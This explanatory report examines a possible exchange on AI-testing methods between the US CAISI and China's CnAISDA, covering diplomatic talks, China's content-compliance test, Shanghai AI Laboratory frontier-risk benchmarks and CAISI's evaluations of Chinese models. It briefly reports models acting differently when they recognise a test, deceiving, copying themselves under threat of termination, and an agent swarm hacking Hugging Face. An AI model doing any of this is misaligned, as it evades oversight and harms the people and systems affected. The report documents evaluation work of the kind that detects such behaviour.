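# Technical exchanges on AI testing between US and Chinese evaluation bodies

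## The two evaluation bodies and the state of official talks

In the proposed technical exchange on AI testing, American and Chinese specialists who test advanced AI models would compare their methods for building tests, running them, and judging whether the results are trustworthy. The most likely American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The main Chinese candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes.

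Neither government has announced such an exchange. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, but they did not mention testing, CAISI or CnAISDA in the paragraphs they published on the agreement. Finance and trade officials have led the talks so far. Anyone proposing an exchange between testers has to work out where it would fit.

### What an AI evaluation involves

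An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, to test whether a model can break into computers, a tester might set up 40 practice machines, each with a known security flaw and a hidden file, and instruct the model to fetch the files. A simple program can mark the answers, because the model can only learn a file's contents by breaking in. The score is the share of files the model fetches.

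Most of the difficulty in testing a model is in bringing out its full ability. Testers use the term elicitation for the prompting, tools, training and computing time this takes. A model that can only write text in a chat window will score almost nothing on a hacking test, but the same model may do far better with a command line, a longer time limit and a set of hacking tools.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. If a model has probability *p* of breaking into a given machine on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.1, that chance is 10% for one attempt and about 65% for ten. Two teams could test the same model on the same machines and correctly report scores of 10% and 65% because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

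Chance also affects the score. For a model with a true success rate of 30%, the standard error on 40 machines is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, so a second run on 40 fresh machines of the same kind could easily come out at 23% or 37%. Scores can also mislead if the tasks were on the internet, because the model may have learned the answers in training. To avoid this, testers keep some questions secret, in a "held-out test set". Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

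A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to bring it out. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which, and this is the basic reason for discussing methods separately from results.

Developers test their own models, but they also profit from releasing them. Governments have reasons to run their own tests, especially on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments have information about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not, some of it classified. They also buy AI systems and want to know what foreign models can do. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described calls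 for independent safety evaluations and common global standards as more urgent since then.

### CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and placed it inside NIST, an agency best known for measurement and technical standards. The institute had no power to inspect a company or hold back a model, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after their release. Before the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested models from both companies.

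President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and gave it a new mandate. He made it the government's main contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. He also told it to seek voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, especially those useful for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons.

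Lutnick also directed CAISI to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including how widely people adopt them and whether they contain backdoors. CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Another of its tasks was to represent American interests abroad and guard against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. CAISI has a recognised international role, so meeting foreign testers is part of its ordinary business. But in an exchange, Chinese participants would be meeting the office that examines their country's models as the products of an adversary.

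CAISI's legal basis was weak from the start. One Commerce Secretary created the institute by administrative decision and another redirected it the same way, both without a dedicated act of Congress. Its money came through NIST's budget, in which Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal year 2024. Its head, remit and size can therefore change quickly, and a planner would need to confirm all three shortly before any meeting.

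CAISI's place within the government also complicates an exchange, because it answers to the Commerce Department, which restricts China's access to advanced chips, while the Treasury leads the AI talks with China. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again on 16 November 2026 to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had openly disagreed with Lutnick over chip controls, though he played down their differences that week. An exchange involving CAISI would need the consent of both departments.

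### CnAISDA

CnAISDA first appeared publicly in Paris in February 2025, around the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. Other countries had already set up AI safety institutes, but foreign officials had no obvious Chinese counterpart to contact. CnAISDA was created to be that counterpart, and its main work is to represent China among these institutes.

The Chinese body is better described as a network than as the single organisation with its own officers that its English name suggests. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It is based at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory with government backing; the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry; the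 Shanghai AI Laboratory; and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

CnAISDA is a network, whereas CAISI is a government office. CnAISDA has no authority over AI developers, no single staff of testers and no budget of its own. The members that test models do so separately, using their own equipment and questions and reporting to their own superiors. Legal power over AI services belongs chiefly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose required tests deal largely with prohibited content.

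A representative of CnAISDA can attend a meeting and express a Chinese view, but cannot commit the Shanghai AI Laboratory to run a test or the industry ministry's institute to share a procedure. The people who build the tests work for the network's member institutions, so an invitation addressed only to CnAISDA might bring senior academics with good access to Beijing and nobody who has recently run an evaluation. It would be safer to name the member institutions in the invitation and ask which ministry has to approve their attendance.

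The two bodies share no established forum. When the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, the founding members were nine countries and the European Union, and China was not among them. The two bodies would therefore have to work through direct contact, which depends on what their governments have agreed.

### The official talks, May to December 2026

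American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in 2024, and the current series of contacts began with Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed there. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two countries had agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok wrote that the leaders had discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. The September documents fit Lim and Kok's account better, because they present the dialogue as newly established.

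Prospects for official talks looked poor over the summer. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the charge groundless. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, with AI on the agenda.

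Bessent told reporters after the meeting that a US–China AI dialogue now existed and might reconvene in about two months. The United States had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, though he did not explain how it would work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The Chinese state news agency's report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end.

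On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first dialogue on AI and placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators are used to bargaining over tariffs and purchases, so a discussion of test design held under that mechanism could become another item to trade or suspend.

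Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of results. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China, lists AI seventh of eight items. The two paragraphs on AI differ in a few words, but they are nearly the same length and follow the same order, which suggests that officials negotiated them together.

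| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
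| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," a term researchers normally use for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to adopt the new term, but the Chinese document uses "AI" throughout. In November, Chinese state media also kept "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and used "super intelligence" for Trump's, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The difference looks harmless while both sides mean today's models, but someone could later argue that a dialogue on "super intelligence" covers only future systems. An exchange of testing methods would therefore do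 better to list the kinds of model it covers.

Neither text defines an incident. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier direct lines between the two countries give some reason for caution. Lim and Kok recalled that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. They also quoted Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who was more hopeful. He thought the two sides could have an alert system without first establishing strategic trust, as long as they recognised that they share vulnerabilities. He said the system would need, among other things, a protocol for classifying incidents.

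Risk classification is probably the closest the official agenda comes to testing. After the Washington summit, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November round might cover. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article listed three directions: common standards for classifying and grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider international framework for AI governance. Testing methods were not on the list, but the first item included defining which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control, and officials who agree on a definition will eventually need a way to measure whether a model meets it.

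In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the logical next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He also saw an idea that is already policy in the United States as an obstacle.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump also rejected global regulation of AI in November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). A non-binding bilateral comparison of test methods is compatible with this position, but a joint standard that companies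 had to meet probably would not be.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Early in the month Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, that the administration had begun work on a new round of dialogue and that the two capitals were setting up direct channels for prompt warnings. This account comes from the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Its headline describes the round as already launched, but Bessent's quoted words could equally describe preparations. On 17 November EconoTimes still listed the talks as due. A week later Abiri's article described them as scheduled for November and gave no sign that they had happened. As of early December no public report shows that the round was held, who attended, or whether anyone raised testing methods. The officials may have met privately, or the talks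 may have been postponed.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue round or the incident channel. The next day, Bessent claimed that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general remark about human control, so the evidence for the military commitment comes from the American side. Even if both presidents made that commitment, it would not require either country to test a model or explain how it does so.

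Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the tariff truce and a set of import duty cuts are on the agenda.

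## What Chinese evaluators test: content rules and catastrophic risk

Chinese institutions test AI models for two purposes. Content-security compliance testing checks whether a model's output obeys Chinese rules on prohibited political, social and legal content, and companies must do it before they launch a generative AI service for the public. Catastrophic-risk testing looks for abilities or behaviour that could cause mass harm, such as help with weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of human control. Laboratories and developers do this testing mostly by choice.

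Given CAISI's mandate, its staff would have most to discuss with the Chinese teams that study catastrophic risk, some of which publish detailed results.

### The compulsory content test

To launch a model legally in China, a company must first file it (备案) with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards, according to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The filing must include a safety assessment. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out the assessment method in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A company may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does its own, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters must sign the report.

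The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on TC260-003. It took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction lists filing among its uses, so a company seeking approval has good reason to follow it. The standard is aimed mainly at public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. It does not cover models that a laboratory keeps for internal use, however capable they are.

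The test starts from a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
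- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

The company then builds three question banks and updates them at least once a month. The general bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more on each of the 17 risks in the "core values" and discrimination groups and 20 or more on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose how to distribute the remaining 870.

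Another bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The last bank holds at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Without it, a company could pass by training its model to refuse anything sensitive.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the general bank and read the model's answers. They also draw at least 1,000 and have software check the answers, using keywords or a classification model. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The testers judge the model's raw output, before any filter in the finished service changes it. They also draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model has to meet every pass mark, as this invented example shows.

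| Check | Questions drawn | Pass mark | Example model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 931 acceptable (93.1%) | Pass |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 918 acceptable (91.8%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 291 refused (97%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 18 refused (6%) | Fail |

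The example model fails because it refused 18 legitimate questions and the limit is 15. Its developer could make it only slightly less cautious, because it now refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions and must refuse at least 285.

Luck also affects the result, because the pass marks make no allowance for sampling error. A model that wrongly refuses exactly 5% of all such questions would exceed the limit on more than four in ten samples of questions. The standard also suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Its rules on question banks don't require the company to keep the final questions out of training, as a tester with a held-out test set would.

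An overall pass mark of 90% can hide a complete failure on one subject. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a general bank are about terrorism, a model could answer all 50 unacceptably and still score up to 97.5%. An average score may be good enough for judging a chatbot's politeness, but evaluators testing whether a model will help with weapons care about the worst answer it can give.

One clause of TC260-003 did tell companies to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and to consider whether a model could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The clause had no questions or pass mark attached. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by an American think tank, noted that the first draft of the national standard left out long-term risks. The final version has no such clause in its requirements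 for training data, models and safety measures or its list of 31 risks. A company can therefore complete the content test without checking whether its model can hack a server.

### Catastrophic-risk tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute and a member of CnAISDA. In 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia AI also runs a public platform that tracks how Chinese and foreign models score on tests of frontier risks.

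The framework defines "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. To judge how close a model is to a line, evaluators consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. They then place the model in one of three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation, and the developer has to restrict development or deployment of a red-zone model.

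The first edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to seven areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception.

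*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas in February, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The tests covered eight Chinese models and five American ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A Chinese state-backed laboratory therefore tests American models much as CAISI tests Chinese ones.

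Their hacking test, PACEbench, has 32 practice environments. In 17, the model attacks a single machine with a known flaw. Seven have several machines, and in most of these the model must work out which ones are vulnerable. In five, the model must break into one machine and use that machine to reach the next. The other three put a firewall in front of the flaw.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 80 steps per attempt on the single machines and 150 on the rest. One success in five attempts counted as a pass. The overall score is a weighted average of the success rates in the four groups:

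score = 0.2 × single + 0.3 × several + 0.3 × chained + 0.2 × defended

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. Models that could exploit a flaw on a single machine often failed when the same kind of flaw was on a network that included machines that weren't vulnerable. No model completed the longest attack chain, although Claude and Gemini broke into its first machine.

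The report also shows why testers would want to question each other directly. According to its text, no model got past a firewall, but its table of scores lists one success each in three tasks for Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, GPT-5.2's overall score falls from 0.280 to about 0.213.

The scores for the chained attacks include 0.067 and 0.133, but five tasks marked pass or fail can only give multiples of 0.2. The researchers probably gave partial credit, which their formula does not mention. They could clarify this in a few minutes, and the answer would affect any comparison with an American result.

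Outside hacking, Liu and colleagues found that flaws in 1–5% of a model's training data were enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. They also tested whether an agent under constant threat of termination would copy itself to other machines, and how far models could change each other's opinions. Training the target models to resist persuasion reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62%. These tests address deception and loss of control, which American and British testers also study.

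The similarity extends to tools. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Shanghai laboratory has used Inspect, the evaluation software built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Shared software makes it easier to rerun another team's test, though teams could still differ in how they elicit a model's capabilities and mark its answers. The same article described China's AI safety field as still far less mature than America's in both technical work and policy.

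### Open-weight models and Moonshot's cut

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run their trained parameters. This changes what testers need to measure, because users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it once it is released. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a guide to this problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the red and yellow lines from the second edition of the Shanghai framework but argues that open-weight models should trigger them at a lower level of measured ability.

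They recommended that developers attack their own models before release by fine-tuning them on harmful material and editing their weights, then measure what the models can do. Testing only the model as released would understate the danger. American testers would recognise this as worst-case elicitation.

The guide described Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

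For the same reason, the compulsory content test is limited in what it can show about an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues cited research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. A model that refused 97% of forbidden questions on the day of filing could refuse almost none after someone downloaded and retrained it.

Removing dangerous material before training is harder to reverse, and Moonshot, a Beijing developer, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

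| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro would otherwise have scored 57 points higher than its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points. A model that is good at programming can probably work out many attacks without being trained on them. Tse and colleagues also warned that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies later.

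The comparison between the two versions is more interesting for an exchange of methods than either score. Moonshot gave the same test to a version of the model trained on cyberattack material and a version trained without it, which is how one would measure the effect of a safeguard. American testers could ask what counted as cyberattack material, how many attempts each version had, and how much of the lost ability returned after fine-tuning. Moonshot could answer all three questions without handing over an exploit.

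### Testing at other Chinese institutions

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests for both content violations and catastrophic risk. Its Fangsheng platform checks outputs for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". The first version of CAICT's AI safety benchmark, published in April 2024, also looked for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An update in May 2025 gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact.

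ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, first took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. It corrected this in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding that CAICT had also run detailed tests of coding models. In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI). It classed two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

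CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT withheld the model's name, as it does with most of its results, so an outside laboratory cannot repeat the test. Companies register for CAICT's tests voluntarily. The 2026 round was planned for June and July and was to end with certificates and public results.

The computer scientist Andrew Yao leads a team at Tsinghua University that is building safety benchmarks and ways to automate frontier evaluations. He described its progress at a CnAISDA workshop in July 2026 and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The workshop account from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), gives no scores or test designs.

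At the same workshop, Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. In software engineering, a maturity model assigns an organisation a level based on how well it manages its work. If the Shanghai model works the same way, it would rate a developer's safety procedures, not what the developer's AI can do. The institute's account does not list the model's levels or criteria, so an American team should ask for them before agreeing to discuss it as a test.

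*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents another frontier-risk benchmark, built by researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng Yi, one of the paper's senior authors, is also a leader of CnAISDA, which could put American testers in touch with the team.

The state has its own document on these risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It is easy to confuse with the second edition of the Shanghai laboratory's framework, which has a similar name and the same version number.

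A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis said the new edition of the state framework covered open-source models and catastrophic risks in more depth, and described the science of measuring such risks as immature in China and elsewhere. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* called the first edition a "toolbox" and not a new law. The framework shows that Chinese regulators recognise catastrophic risks, but companies still have no pass mark for them.

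### Does Chinese "AI safety" mean censorship?

The China Media Project has argued that in China "AI safety" is a Party-led programme that puts political security first. Its analysts pointed to the filing requirement and called the regulator's standards "worlds away" from what Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, means by safety. Clark had seen more convergence, because the Shanghai laboratory's first report covered many of the same risks that American and British evaluators study and used similar methods.

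The official texts give the China Media Project considerable support. The first risk listed in the national standard is inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. TC260-003 also tells companies to guide their models towards "positive" content. Because a model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, it has to answer questions about China's political system and history while keeping to the approved line.

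In a report summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the outcome very severe but unlikely in the near term.

Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that frontier regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Voluntary promises have not made up for the lack of a requirement. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese company that signed the international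 commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them.

Even so, the compulsory test covers more than censorship. Only eight of the 31 risks fall under "socialist core values", and those eight include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which American companies also restrict. A bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 400 on these eight risks. Most of the other risks concern discrimination, privacy, intellectual property and accuracy. The standard also calls for companies to check their models regularly for backdoors, and one of CAISI's tasks is to look for backdoors in Chinese models.

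The description fits the Shanghai laboratory's risk reports even less well. A test of whether an agent can move from one hacked machine to another has no political content. The laboratory also published results in which American models scored higher than Chinese ones, which is some evidence against the suspicion that its tests are designed to flatter domestic companies.

Still, the two kinds of testing often share staff and institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped draft TC260-003, and CAICT tests for both offensive content and insecure code. An invitation therefore needs to name specialists as well as institutions. An American team interested in hacking could ask for the people who built PACEbench, and one interested in deception or self-replication could ask for the people who built the tests for those risks. CAICT's coding team and Moonshot's cyber testers also do work an American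 evaluator would recognise. The Tsinghua team may too, but it would need to show its test designs first.

Translation adds another difficulty because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". In English-language discussions of AI, safety usually refers to accidents and unintended behaviour, and security to deliberate attacks. The national standard's own English title uses "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because they thought the document was mainly about preventing accidents. An English reader could not infer from either word that most of the test concerns prohibited content.

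Suppose a Chinese official proposes an exchange on testing AI *anquan*, and the interpreter says "AI safety". The Americans might prepare to discuss loss of control, while the Chinese ministry sends specialists in the filing rules. If the Americans instead propose talks on "AI security", meaning hacking and weapons, the interpreter will probably say *anquan* again, and the Chinese side could reasonably expect the talks to cover political content. The two governments could sign the same sentence, understand it differently, and later accuse each other of changing the subject.

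Negotiators can avoid this by describing the test itself in both languages. An agenda item might read "measuring whether a model can exploit known software flaws on an isolated network", with a note that the discussion does not cover compliance with either country's content rules.

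## What CAISI tests, and its evaluations of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published at least five evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The evaluations cover the models' hacking and other abilities, their security weaknesses and their political bias. Chinese testers would probably read them before any meeting.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current remit. The five evaluations were published under the old name, but a formal invitation would need to use the new one.

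### Test areas and classified partners

CAISI's remit covers "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, as well as hacking, weapons and backdoors. Its tests for influence have measured how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's position on political subjects.

CAISI has published far more on hacking than on weapons. In biology, its 2026 reports cover only how readily and in how much detail a model answers sensitive questions, not whether the answers are correct. The reports give no results for chemical weapons.

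CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. NIST lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as CAISI's partners on methods and tests that need other expertise. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their scientists can judge whether a model's answer reveals secret information. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force on national-security testing that included ten of the department's laboratories.

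CAISI worked with universities and other federal agencies to build private benchmarks for its first DeepSeek evaluation, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the announcement, NIST does not specify which agencies helped build which benchmarks. Before offering to discuss a private test, CAISI would have to check whether another agency has a say in it.

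### The June 2026 order on hacking tests

On 2 June 2026 Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigned a new classified test of AI models' hacking ability to other agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop the test. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only one of the bodies that the three agencies must consult.

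Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using the framework as a basis for compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the framework as having mandatory implications.

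The order clarifies what CAISI can discuss with Chinese testers. The classified benchmark and its threshold belong to the NSA, so CAISI's staff can decline questions about them and still discuss their own unclassified tests. But they could not say how well a model must hack before Washington considers it dangerous, which is an obvious question for Chinese testers to ask. An exchange would also need the consent of the Treasury, which shares responsibility for the tests that CAISI must keep out of the exchange.

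### How CAISI runs a Chinese model

The five evaluations differ in scope.

| Published | Chinese models | Main American models compared | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, political narratives, adoption |
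| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading models for hacking | Hacking ability and safeguards |

Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that CAISI downloaded the first DeepSeek models and ran them itself. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. The developer could not see the questions or change the model during the test. But CAISI warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

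CAISI made some effort to bring out GLM-5.2's full ability. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and maximum reasoning, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors in the set-up. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

For tasks that require tools, CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, the British evaluation software that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used. CAISI limits many of these tasks by "weighted tokens". A token is a short piece of text, and the formula is:

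weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

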